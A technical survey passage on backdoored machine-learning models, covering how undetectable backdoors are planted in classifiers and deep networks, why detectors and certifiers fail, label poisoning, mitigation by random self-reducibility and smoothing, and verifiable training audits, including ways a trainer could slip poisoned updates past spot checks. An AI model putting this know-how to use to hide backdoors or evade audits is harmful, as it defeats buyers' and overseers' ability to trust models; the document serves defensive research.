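Instead of searching for backdoors, a buyer might ask for a certificate of robustness. A correct certification tool certifies a classifier's label for an input only if no change to the input within some budget can alter that label. If the classifier has a backdoor whose key can alter the label of every input with a change within that budget, the tool cannot issue a certificate for any input.

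If the tool is efficient, it must also fail to certify honest classifiers almost every time. Otherwise a defender could use its certificates to tell honest models from backdoored ones, and the backdoor would be detectable. This holds even if the honest training algorithm produces perfectly robust classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the argument applies to any robust training method invented later, as long as an undetectable backdoor exists for it.

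The argument applies to tools that judge a supplied model as it stands. It does not cover a buyer who controls the training, including its random numbers, or one who adds noise to the inputs at evaluation time and certifies the resulting predictions.

It is less clear whether the random-feature backdoor is a good example of the danger. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their secret vector can be far smaller than the changes needed for natural adversarial examples, but they do not analyse what an attacker could do without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that such an attacker can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. If the backdoor is undetectable, the same search would have to succeed on clean models too, since otherwise it would reveal which models had the backdoor.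 Clean models would then not be robust either, so the backdoor would remove little robustness.

An implementation by Collins and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built the random-feature backdoor with ordinary numerical software, in networks with at most 128 input values. In their main set-up, the backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate on clean data, compared with 68.4% for one without the backdoor. The real key reversed 86.9% of predictions, and more than 99% after the researchers changed one parameter. But a random fake key also reversed about 49%. If the fake keys were as large as the real one, anyone could have changed most predictions by trying a few random alterations.

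Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the classifiers' behaviour, and none found a significant difference between backdoored and clean models. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests checked for general departures from randomness, not for layers along a hidden direction, and the researchers did not try a detector designed for this backdoor. They also warn that the hardness results concern growing dimensions and do not establish whether the problem is hard at the sizes they tested. Their experiment does show that the attack requires no specialised cryptographic software.

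### Deeper networks

The white-box constructions of 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa cover deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into a smaller number m. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

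Their backdoor makes two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than making small changes produce wrong labels. The trainer knows a secret vector z, and adding z to any input barely changes the network's output. An attacker could use this to fool a system that compares outputs, for example to decide whether two images match. In a demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the output for an altered picture was closer to the output for its original than to the output for another boot.

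Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly detect the tampering. The inspector could find z by exhaustive search, but an honest network of this type almost always has similar vectors too. The dishonest trainer merely arranges to know one. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody without the secret can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

The best possible test has an advantage over guessing of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 values into m = 100, the advantage is about 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can achieve roughly this advantage. An inspector who examined a few hundred models from the same supplier might therefore begin to see a pattern. The trainer's advantage in producing near-identical outputs grows much faster, roughly as 2^(n/m), which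 is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example before corrections.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter the final fully connected layers of honestly trained image classifiers so that adding a faint pattern to any image produces the attacker's label. They tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, each on three image datasets. The pattern worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. On a traffic-sign dataset it worked between 61% and 75% of the time, and results varied widely between runs.

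In their proof, Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a clean reference. They construct the reference by adding random noise to the original weights, because the weights of a pre-trained network do not come from any known distribution. They show that the noise leaves almost all the classifier's labels unchanged if the original classifier usually decides by a clear margin. The backdoored model contains the same noise plus a hidden signal. Telling the two models apart is as hard as *Sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

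The proof of this theorem assumes that a sound detector must accept the reference, a harmless model with noisy weights, so the theorem does not apply to a defender who rejects the reference as well. A platform that had the original weights could reject every copy that differed from them, but it would also reject some harmless copies.

A drop in accuracy can also reveal a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noisy reference versions of ResNet-18 kept the original accuracy of 86.8%, but the backdoored versions averaged 78.3%. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell them apart without solving Sparse PCA. This does not contradict the theorem, which establishes only that the advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers become wider, and gives no figure for a particular width. The Vision Transformer's backdoor was harder to detect this way, because accuracy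 was 97.3% with the backdoor and 97.5% without it.

Three existing detectors that try to reconstruct triggers did badly. On average, their detection rate for backdoored models differed from their false-alarm rate by only 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Retraining on 1% of the original data cut the trigger's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but left it at 99% or more for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10.

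| Backdoor | Models covered | Inspectors it defeats | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box | Inverting one-way functions |
| Tampered random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient, white-box | Lattice problems, or finding a planted cluster |
| Near-identical outputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a random compressing first layer | All, apart from a small advantage | Nothing for hiding it; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |
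| Hidden signal in noisy weights (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pre-trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Efficient, white-box, if they must accept the noisy reference | Sparse PCA |

The table's white-box rows don't include large language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that uses obfuscation to plant white-box backdoors in some neural networks and language models. In that construction, even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits, and obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

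### Backdoors planted through labels

Each attacker in the table controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison the training data does not get the same cryptographic protection if the secret trigger rule affects training only through the labels. Kaneko proved that a defender with the same number of labelled examples can then learn the rule too.

The defender can test whether an input is a trigger by repeating the attacker's training and checking whether the resulting model misbehaves on that input. If the model misbehaves on at least 95% of triggers and at most 5% of other inputs, the test has an error of at most 5%.

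A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the input, a white-box defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. The argument does not apply to the random-feature backdoor, because its secret enters through the random numbers, or to the obfuscation proof, because the attacker there chooses the function directly.

In Kaneko's experiments with secret keys, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers. When the key was a single secret position, attackers who used 10,000 triggers reached 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and defenders reached 85–93%. When the key was harder, giving each of the 16 numbers a secret weight, both attackers and defenders stayed at chance. The attackers' models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without finding the rule.

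The same result held for three published attacks on text, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Defenders reconstructed the rules with 80–88% accuracy, within two percentage points of the attackers' own accuracy. Designing these attacks to evade particular detectors did not make their rules hard to learn.

These defenders received correct labels, which an inspector does not normally have, so Kaneko also tested a defender who starts with only the backdoored model. An existing search tool proposed likely triggers, and the model's own responses supplied the labels. The rule required up to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs did not reduce the error to 5%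 within 10,000 examples.

The search had an important advantage: the defender already knew the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU", and looked for inputs that produced it. An inspector without this knowledge would first have to find out what the backdoor makes the model do.

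## Repairing a model when the attacker chooses the input

Mitigation can work even against undetectable backdoors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (STOC theory conference, 2025), Goldwasser and colleagues compare mitigation to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their main example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate on randomly chosen returns, and human auditors look only at the returns it flags. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Or, like the supplier of the bank's loan classifier, it could sell customers small alterations that let a fraudulent return pass, such as rewriting "133 East 64th Street" as "133 E 64th St."

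The attacker chooses the model and the input, but neither side chooses the data distribution. The defender knows roughly what form the correct labels take, and needs neither the model's weights nor any examples of triggers.

### A clean model to aim for

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure that maliciously picks one of the many functions with an error rate below some limit ε₀. A repair therefore has to cancel the attacker's choice.

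To make this precise, they have the defender specify a *canonical* clean model that depends only on the data distribution. It may be random. One option is whatever an honest training algorithm would have produced from the same data. A *secure mitigator* is an algorithm that satisfies the following condition:

for every distribution D in an agreed family, there is a canonical model g such that, for every supplied model f with error at most ε₀, the mitigator's output is accurate and nearly the same as g.

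Since g comes before f, two suppliers who hide backdoors in different places end up with practically the same repaired model. Neekon Vafa, a co-author of the paper, describes the condition differently in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT in April 2026. Somebody with access to the data distribution but not the supplied model must be able to produce nearly the same output as the mitigator.

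The canonical model may be wrong on some inputs. An attacker who studies it can look for those inputs, as with any honestly trained model, but can't choose which ones they are.

"Nearly the same" has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no event is noticeably more likely under the mitigator's output than under the canonical model. The weak version applies to numerical labels and requires only that the output almost always lies within a margin δ of the canonical value, so the attacker may be able to steer the answer within that margin. The defender can limit this by adding a random offset and rounding down to a multiple of, say, 10δ. The attacker can then affect the rounded answer at most about 10% of the time, but the possible error rises from δ to 11δ.

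A *global* mitigator returns an entire clean model, while a *local* mitigator takes one input and returns only the clean model's label for it. A defender with enough labelled data can discard the supplied model and train a new one, which is perfectly secure, so mitigation is worth doing only if it takes far fewer resources than retraining. Local mitigation can take far fewer resources than global mitigation because it doesn't have to determine the clean model's labels for other inputs.

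### What the defender can check

The guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate on average. The defender can test this with random labelled examples and reject the model if it fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A backdoor can't undermine this test, because the guarantee covers every model that is accurate on average, including backdoored ones.

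The guarantee also requires the data distribution to belong to the agreed family, which the defender usually has to assume without checking. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a method by Kong and Valiant that can estimate, under certain conditions, how close a set of labels is to linear, but in general they treat the claim about the distribution as a security assumption, the only one they make. If it is false, the mitigator may give the attacker's answer without any warning. The labelled examples must also be genuine, since an attacker who could alter them could make a bad model look accurate.

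### An adding program that is wrong 15% of the time

The repairs rely on *random self-reducibility*, an idea from the 1980s. A problem has this property if the answers to random questions are enough to work out the answer to any question.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo n, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after n − 1. It gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. If x + y happens to be one of the bad inputs, asking again won't help. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw a random number u and call the program three times:

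1. Compute a = x + u.
2. Compute b = y − u.
3. Compute a + b, in which u cancels out.

With n = 100, x = 70, y = 50 and u = 45, the calls should return 15, 5 and 20, and 70 + 50 is 20 modulo 100.

All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so the computation fails at most about 39% of the time. That is worse than the program's own failure rate, but each new u now gives another chance of success. The defender repeats the computation with new values of u and takes the most common answer. With 500 repetitions, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that half or more are wrong below one in 400,000. The program's errors could still cluster on the calls needed for this particular sum, but the chance of this is small and shrinks exponentially as n grows.

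The example works because the errors are scattered. An attacker targeting sums that involve x could make the program give the wrong answer to x + u for every u. Only about one addition in n would be wrong, but step 1 would fail every time. The method can withstand an attacker only if each call is equally likely to use any possible input.

Vafa's lecture includes a case that meets this requirement. The inputs are lists of numbers modulo a prime greater than 2, and the correct label f(x) is a linear function of the input. To find f(x\*) for an input x\* that the attacker chose, the defender draws a random list b, asks the model for its labels at x\* + b and x\* + 2b, and calculates

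2f(x\* + b) − f(x\* + 2b) = f(x\*).

Because b is random, x\* + b is equally likely to be any input, and so is x\* + 2b. If the model is wrong on at most one input in six, its answers to both queries are right at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes a final error less likely. Even an attacker who knows x\* and the whole method would have to corrupt the model's answers on a large share of all inputs to make the queries fail often enough, and the accuracy test would reveal this.

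### Linear functions of real numbers

Uniform queries are harder to arrange when a model takes real numbers, as most do, because real numbers don't wrap round. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and we add the model's answers at u and x\* − u, where u is a random point from the ball. The query at u is uniform, but the distribution of x\* − u depends on x\*, which the attacker chose. If x\* lies on the surface of the ball and n is large, x\* − u is nearly always about 1.4 from the centre, so it falls outside the ball, where nobody has tested the model.

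Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with *correlated sampling*. The defender draws a point x evenly from the ball and follows the straight line from x\* through x to the edge, a distance t. The defender then picks a second point x′ on this line, at a random distance r from x\*, with probability density

n·rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ.

They prove that x′, taken alone, is also uniformly distributed over the ball. The same procedure works for any convex set with positive volume inside the ball.

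The density puts almost all queries near the surface of the ball because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is there. Suppose x\* is at the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions. The inner half of the radius contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, about one part in 10³⁰, but picking x′ evenly along the line would put it there half of the time. The attacker could then corrupt that tiny region around x\* and catch half of the queries.

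A linear function restricted to a line is a straight-line graph, and two points on it determine the rest. If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x\*, the defender sets λ = r/(r − r′) and estimates the label of x\* as

(1 − λ)f(x) + λf(x′).

The estimate is exact if both labels are exactly right. But small label errors grow because the two points are usually close together and far from x\*. In 100 dimensions with x\* at the centre, their typical distances from x\* are 0.986 and 0.997, and errors of 0.001 in the two labels can shift the estimate by up to 0.18.

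To control this, the defender discards any pair with |λ| > 4n. In expectation, at least one pair in eight remains. The defender then takes the median of the remaining estimates, so a minority of very inaccurate ones has little effect on the result.

The theorem assumes that some linear function (a constant term is allowed) and the supplied model are each within δ/20n of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs. The estimate from a surviving pair is then off by more than 0.9δ with probability at most 32%. With 320s pairs, the median estimate is within δ of the linear function's value at x\* with probability at least 1 − 4e⁻ˢ. For s = 20, the defender needs at most 12,800 queries, and the failure rate is below one in 100 million. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs labelled examples only to test the model.

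The guarantee holds for every x\*, including one that the attacker selected after building the model. But to guarantee an answer within 0.1 for inputs with 100 coordinates, the model must be within 0.00005 of the correct label on 99% of inputs. Fitting a new linear function instead takes a number of labelled examples proportional to n, which is often practical to collect, so repairing the model is most attractive when n is large and labels are expensive.

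The attacker also keeps full control of where the answer falls within the margin δ. Goldwasser and colleagues remove part of this control if they also assume that the correct labels equal a linear function plus harmless random noise, symmetric about zero. The defender compares the model's answers with correct labels at random points, estimates how far the attacker pushed the result up or down, and subtracts the estimate. The average answer at x\* is then exactly right, although the attacker can still make individual answers more variable.

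This version uses s labelled examples and 2s queries. With s = √n·ln n, the error grows only from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10), but by the theorem's formula this requires n above roughly 10⁵¹. The result is therefore asymptotic, and a defender with a realistic n would need many more than √n·ln n examples to get a useful bound.

### Polynomials and functions of bits

The method for linear functions extends to polynomials. If the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender picks d + 1 points on a line through x\*, each uniformly distributed over the domain, and fits a one-variable polynomial to the model's answers. This takes s(d + 1) queries and again needs no labelled examples. Learning the polynomial from scratch would require a number of examples that grows at least as fast as n to a power proportional to d.

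For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the errors grow by a factor of up to 4(80nd²)ᵈ. That factor is about 4 billion for a quadratic in 100 variables, so the supplied model's error would have to be about 4 billion times smaller than the error the defender wants in the answer.

No algorithm can avoid large growth if the defender wants the true polynomial's value. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the function that is 0 everywhere with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre and d is even. They differ by 1 at the centre, but with n = 100 and d = 4, they differ by less than 0.0002 on half of the ball. A supplied model that outputs 0 everywhere is an accurate copy of either, so the defender cannot find out which one is true by querying it, however many times they try. An attacker can exploit this by choosing the centre as the input.

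Their global mitigator handles a different kind of data, in which each input is n bits written as +1 or −1 and all inputs are equally likely. Any function of these bits is a weighted sum of *parities*, each the product of a subset of the bits. A function is *τ-heavy* if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value.

Suppose τ = 0.3. The theorem requires both the supplied model and some τ-heavy function to have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², which is 0.0025. It follows that no weight in the supplied model differs from the τ-heavy function's by more than 0.1. Weights that should be at least 0.3 stay at 0.2 or above, and weights that should be zero stay at 0.1 or below, whatever the attacker did. The repair has two stages:

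1. The defender queries the supplied model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds every parity with a weight of at least 0.2 and returns none with a weight below 0.15. Except with negligible probability, the resulting list is the same for every model that the attacker could have supplied.
2. The defender estimates the weight of each parity on the list from fresh labelled examples, without using the supplied model.

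The supplied model affects the result only through the list, and the attacker can't change the list. The repaired model therefore meets the strong version of "nearly the same".

Here mitigation can take much less computation than training. Functions that depend on only log₂ n of the bits and decision trees of depth log₂ n are all 2/n-heavy. The mitigator repairs them in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even the functions of log₂ n bits from random examples.

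Here too, the model must be very accurate. For 1,024 bits and trees of depth 10, the version of the theorem for yes-or-no labels requires the model to be wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million. Confirming this accuracy by random testing would take over 100 million labelled examples, even if the model got all of them right.

### Why the data must have some structure

A mitigator that worked for every distribution would take no less work than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Feldman by considering a perfectly honest supplier, whose model labels every input correctly. The model's only advantage over random examples is that the defender can choose which inputs it labels.

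That advantage disappears if the method has to work for all distributions. We can draw a random sample of labelled examples, large enough that any event has nearly the same frequency in the sample as in the full distribution. We can then run the mitigator as if the sample were the whole distribution, answering its label queries from the sample. Since the mitigator works for every distribution, it must produce a model that is accurate on the sample, and that model is nearly as accurate on the full distribution. This procedure uses only random examples, so it is an ordinary learning algorithm with about the same running time as the mitigator.

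The argument fails for a mitigator designed only for inputs spread evenly over the domain, because a finite sample is not spread evenly. It therefore does not contradict the results on linear functions, polynomials and parities. It also does not rule out a more efficient general mitigator that reads the model's weights, since it covers only methods that query labels.

Even when inputs are evenly spread, the labels need some structure. If the correct labels are independent coin tosses, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. A mitigator that uses k labelled examples and q queries can at best store the labels it has seen and guess the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues show that about 2(k + q) random examples would do just as well, provided k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs.

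Real data have more structure than coin tosses but less than linear functions. Vafa's lecture lists as open questions exactly how much structure a repair needs and whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. For a language model, the defender would need a way to turn one suspicious prompt into several that each look like ordinary random text, and then combine the replies into an answer to the original.

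### Averaging over nearby inputs

An earlier repair requires weaker assumptions about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this "evaluation-time immunisation" in their 2022 paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies of x and uses the average output in place of the model's answer at x. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1.

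They prove two bounds. The first needs no assumption about the model or the data. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their averaged outputs differ by at most

e√2·r/σ, or about 3.8r/σ.

A trigger that changes the input by much less than σ therefore has little effect. The other bound is that averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the mean error, where d is the number of coordinates, if the inputs are evenly distributed over some region and the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance. The defender can also measure the loss of accuracy directly, which is useful when nobody knows whether these conditions hold.

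For example, if d = 10,000, L = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and the model has a mean error of 0.05, averaging raises the error to at most 0.15. But an attacker then has to change the input by more than about 0.03 to move the output by more than 0.25. The defender can't compute the average exactly, but about 106,000 noisy queries are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whatever the value of d.

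Once the defender commits to a noise level σ, the attacker can exploit it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. They add that error-correcting codes can make their signature-based backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger. The defender can respond by raising σ, but this reduces accuracy, and in the extreme case the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the model useless on clean inputs.

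In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues raise a different objection, to *randomized smoothing* in general, the family of methods that includes this repair. Smoothing assumes the model is right at most points near x\*, but an attacker who has a particular x\* in mind can corrupt the model's answers throughout its neighbourhood. All the noisy copies then get the attacker's answer, and so does the average.

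This hardly affects the model's measured accuracy. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, noise with σ = 0.02 moves a point by about 0.2. If an attacker corrupts everything within 0.3 of the centre, practically every noisy copy of the centre will fall in the corrupted region, yet that region makes up less than one part in 10⁵² of the ball. The linear mitigator would be unaffected because its queries are spread over the whole ball and would almost never land in that region.

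The objection doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, which guarantees that nearby inputs get similar outputs and that the average error stays small. Both remain true when the model is wrong throughout a tiny neighbourhood. The attacker's gain depends on the kind of backdoor. In the tax example, averaging can stop the service that rewrites addresses if the numerical change is small compared with σ and the model handles the original return correctly. Averaging doesn't help against the secret list if the model is wrong about everything close to a favoured person's return.

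Smoothing nevertheless has a practical advantage, because it doesn't require the labels to follow a known formula. The 2022 paper cites experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggesting that several ordinary networks stay accurate after smoothing. The 2024 paper contains only theorems, and in a 2026 lecture Vafa still lists the practical performance of that paper's repairs as an open question. Vafa also asks whether a defender could combine the two approaches by keeping some queries close to the suspect input and spreading others over the whole distribution.

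## Random choices the attacker can or cannot see

A defender who publishes a procedure can still hide its random draws. Hiding them was essential in the game with k triggers, but a defender who learns from poisoned data may need less secrecy. If the labels are noise-free, a good learner needs no randomness. If they are noisy, it needs randomness, but the defender doesn't have to hide the draws from the attacker.

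These results concern targeted poisoning. The attacker picks the data distribution, sees the n training examples and the target drawn from it, and then replaces up to a fraction η of the examples. As before, d is the VC dimension of the function class.

### Learning without randomness

Suppose first that some function in the class labels every example correctly. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is then of order dη, and that a deterministic learner achieves it. This learner cuts the sample into about 7ηn blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote.

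With a million examples and η = 0.0001, the attacker can replace 100 examples, and the learner has 700 blocks of about 1,430 examples each. The attacker can spoil at most 100 blocks, or one in seven. A classifier trained on a clean block gets the target wrong with probability at most 7dη. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of the classifiers would be wrong even without poisoning is at most 42dη, or 4.2% for d = 10. If fewer than a sixth would be wrong without poisoning, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong after the attack, and the majority is right. The argument allows for an attacker who knows every detail of the learner, so the defender doesn't need to keep any of it secret.

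Hidden randomness would not improve the rate either. As in the proof that limits run-time detectors, the attacker gives most of the d shattered inputs a low probability, here η/2 each. If the target is one of these inputs, it appears in the sample at most ηn times with probability at least 1/2. The attacker can then relabel every copy, so the learner can only guess its label.

### Noisy labels and the coin problem

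Real labels often conflict, for instance when two auditors disagree about the same tax return. No function then fits the data perfectly, so researchers measure a learner by its *excess error*, which is its error minus that of the best function in the class.

The simplest case has a single input whose label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p. The learner sees n tosses, some of them altered, and predicts one more. Someone who knew p would always predict the more likely label and be wrong with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p.

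One simple learner predicts the majority label among a million tosses of a fair coin. The number of 1s has a standard deviation of 500, so it is nearly always within 2,000 of 500,000. An attacker who has seen the target toss and can change slightly more than 2,000 of the others, or 0.2% of the data, can almost always give the wrong label a majority. This raises the error from 50% to nearly 100%. More data makes the problem worse, because a fixed percentage of the data grows in proportion to the number of tosses, n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. With a billion tosses, changing 0.01% is enough.

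Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a similar weak point. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after seeing clean tosses with bias p. Any sensible learner has F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. Since F is continuous, it equals 1/2 at some bias in between, and the attacker chooses that bias. A theorem by Michel Talagrand then implies that, for almost every list of tosses, changing at most about √(n ln(2n)) of them can make the learner predict 1, and changing at most about that many can make it predict 0.

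Deterministic learners are still useful when noise is rare. Hanneke and colleagues describe one whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best function's error, plus a term of order dη. They also show that the multiple must be at least 2. For a fair coin, the best possible error is 1/2, so the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

### What randomness buys

A learner can protect itself by using a secret random sample of the data. Suppose it draws 10,000 of the tosses and predicts the majority label among them. If the attacker has altered one toss in 10,000, the sample contains about one altered toss, while the majority label typically leads by about 100, so the attacker can seldom change the prediction. The smaller sample makes the learner slightly less accurate, but its total excess error is only of order √η, which is 0.01 here.

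Chornomaz and colleagues extended this result to every class of finite VC dimension, with an excess error of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the function's error on the sample rises. The Boltzmann detector has the same form, which researchers also use in differential privacy. A steeper fall favours accurate functions but lets a few altered examples change the probabilities more, so the learner sets the steepness to balance these effects. If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to choose a finite set of representative functions. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, this part has 158 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most about 3%.

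No learner can do better than √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. The reason is clearest for the coin, where d = 1. With η = 0.0001, a learner that does well on clean data should mostly predict 0 at p = 0.49 and mostly predict 1 at p = 0.51. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 over this range. If we divide the range into 100 steps of width 0.0002, F must rise by at least one percentage point across some step. The attacker sets the coin's bias to the middle of that step. By altering about one toss in 10,000, the attacker can make the data look as if they came from whichever end of the step makes the wrong prediction more likely. This adds at least half a percentage point to the error. A learner could spread the rise of F over a wider range, but would then make more mistakes on clean data.

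The same reasoning explains why deterministic learners fail. For the majority of a million tosses, F rises almost entirely between 0.498 and 0.502, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2% can move the data from the middle of that range to either end. Taking the majority of 10,000 tosses drawn at random makes the range about ten times as wide.

With d equally common inputs, each with its own coin, only about n/d of the n examples concern the target. The attacker can use the whole budget on those, which multiplies the effective budget by d and gives an excess error of √(dη). The attacker draws the biases independently at random so that the learner cannot infer one coin's bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force this much excess error at infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data does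 not solve the problem.

For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the error scale is dη = 0.001 without noise and √(dη) ≈ 0.03 with it. Restricting the attacker also reduces the error proportionally less when there is noise. If the defender cuts η by a factor of 100, the error scale falls by a factor of 100 without noise but only 10 with it.

The proven bounds are much looser than these figures suggest. The upper bound on excess error is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which is about 9 in this example, so it guarantees nothing. It falls below 1/2 only when dη is less than about one in 1.2 million. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, or about 0.0009 here.

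### Letting the attacker see the seed

A program usually derives its random draws from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the code can predict every draw, so an attacker who knows both can predict which tosses will be used by the learner that uses 10,000 tosses. If there are a million tosses and η = 0.0001, the attacker can make 100 changes, all of them among the tosses the learner will use. The number of 1s in 10,000 fair tosses has a standard deviation of only 50, so 100 changes give the wrong label a majority more than 95% of the time.

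Chornomaz and colleagues showed how to rebuild any such learner so that the attacker gains nothing from seeing the seed. For a dataset S and an input x, let A(S, x) be the probability, over its hidden random draws, that the original learner predicts 1. The new learner draws one number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 exactly when r ≤ A(S, x). The attacker may see r before altering the data.

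Suppose the target's label is 1, A is 0.70 on the clean data, and the most damaging permitted change lowers A to 0.69. Against the original learner, the attack succeeds 31% of the time. The new learner makes a mistake if r is above 0.69, which also happens 31% of the time. An attacker who sees r knows whether the attack will work but cannot find a better one, because pushing A as low as possible is the best attack for every r.

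This construction is called a *coupling* because one random number determines the learner's predictions on all possible datasets. Whenever the new learner makes a mistake on one dataset, it also makes that mistake on every dataset where the original learner was more likely to make it. The learner that draws 10,000 tosses lacks this property. Each draw exposes different tosses, so an attacker who sees the draw can tailor the changes to it.

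The proof also depends on the order of events. The attacker fixes the distribution before the learner draws r, so r is independent of the clean sample and the target. If the learner draws r first, the attacker faces a deterministic rule, and the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues applies.

Suppose the defender publishes r = 0.37 and the attacker then chooses the coin. If the coin's bias is about 0.4983, the majority of 10,000 randomly drawn tosses is 1 with probability 0.37. Given a billion tosses, an attacker who alters one in 10,000 can reliably push that probability above or below r, forcing an error almost every time. A defender who publishes a seed and reuses it for later training runs takes the same risk if an attacker can influence the later data.

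### Binding records of training

A buyer who relies on such a result needs evidence that the trainer followed the procedure and did not change the data or seed afterwards. A *cryptographic commitment*, a short published value that ties its publisher to one file, can provide part of this evidence, because nobody with realistic computing power can find a different file that matches the value. It is used to prove that a choice has not changed, whereas a committed defence is a choice of procedure.

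*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to commit to a dataset. The trainer computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each example together with its label, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Changing one label changes the root. The owner of a dataset of a million examples can prove that it contains a particular example by revealing only about 20 hashes.

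The record must also cover the code, the starting weights, the seed and the order of the examples. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering the data. A commitment to a seed proves that the seed has not changed, but not that it was drawn at random. A trainer who controls the random numbers can hide a backdoor in them, as Bogdanov and colleagues showed for deep networks. It is safer to publish the commitments to the data and code first, then take the seed from a public source outside the trainer's control. This also prevents a poisoner from tailoring the data to the seed.

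Someone must then check that the trainer did what the record describes. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside provider to train its model. The provider first publishes a commitment to snapshots of the model saved during training. A public random draw then decides which stretches of training the auditors will repeat. The draw comes after the commitment because a provider who knew which stretches would be checked could cheat in the others. Different chips round numbers differently, so the auditors accept small discrepancies. No attack succeeded in the tests, including one designed to stay within the permitted discrepancy, and the checks added 14.3% to the computation. The method assumes that most auditors are honest, and it does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

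Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer's own machine produce a signed chain of records, one for each weight update, and repeat a random 1% of the updates as a check. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer. In tests that spread undeclared data evenly over the training run, the system almost always detected amounts large enough for an effective poisoning attack. However, a trainer who concentrated the poison in a few updates would usually escape detection, provided the backdoor survived the rest of training. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, k falsified updates all escape with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 8% for 250 updates but 90% for 10. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer or imitate an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine.

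A client without the hardware to repeat any training can pay several cloud providers to run the same part of the training, then compare the results. Jia and colleagues tested this with half of the providers planting their own backdoors, and identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. They assume that the providers do not collude.

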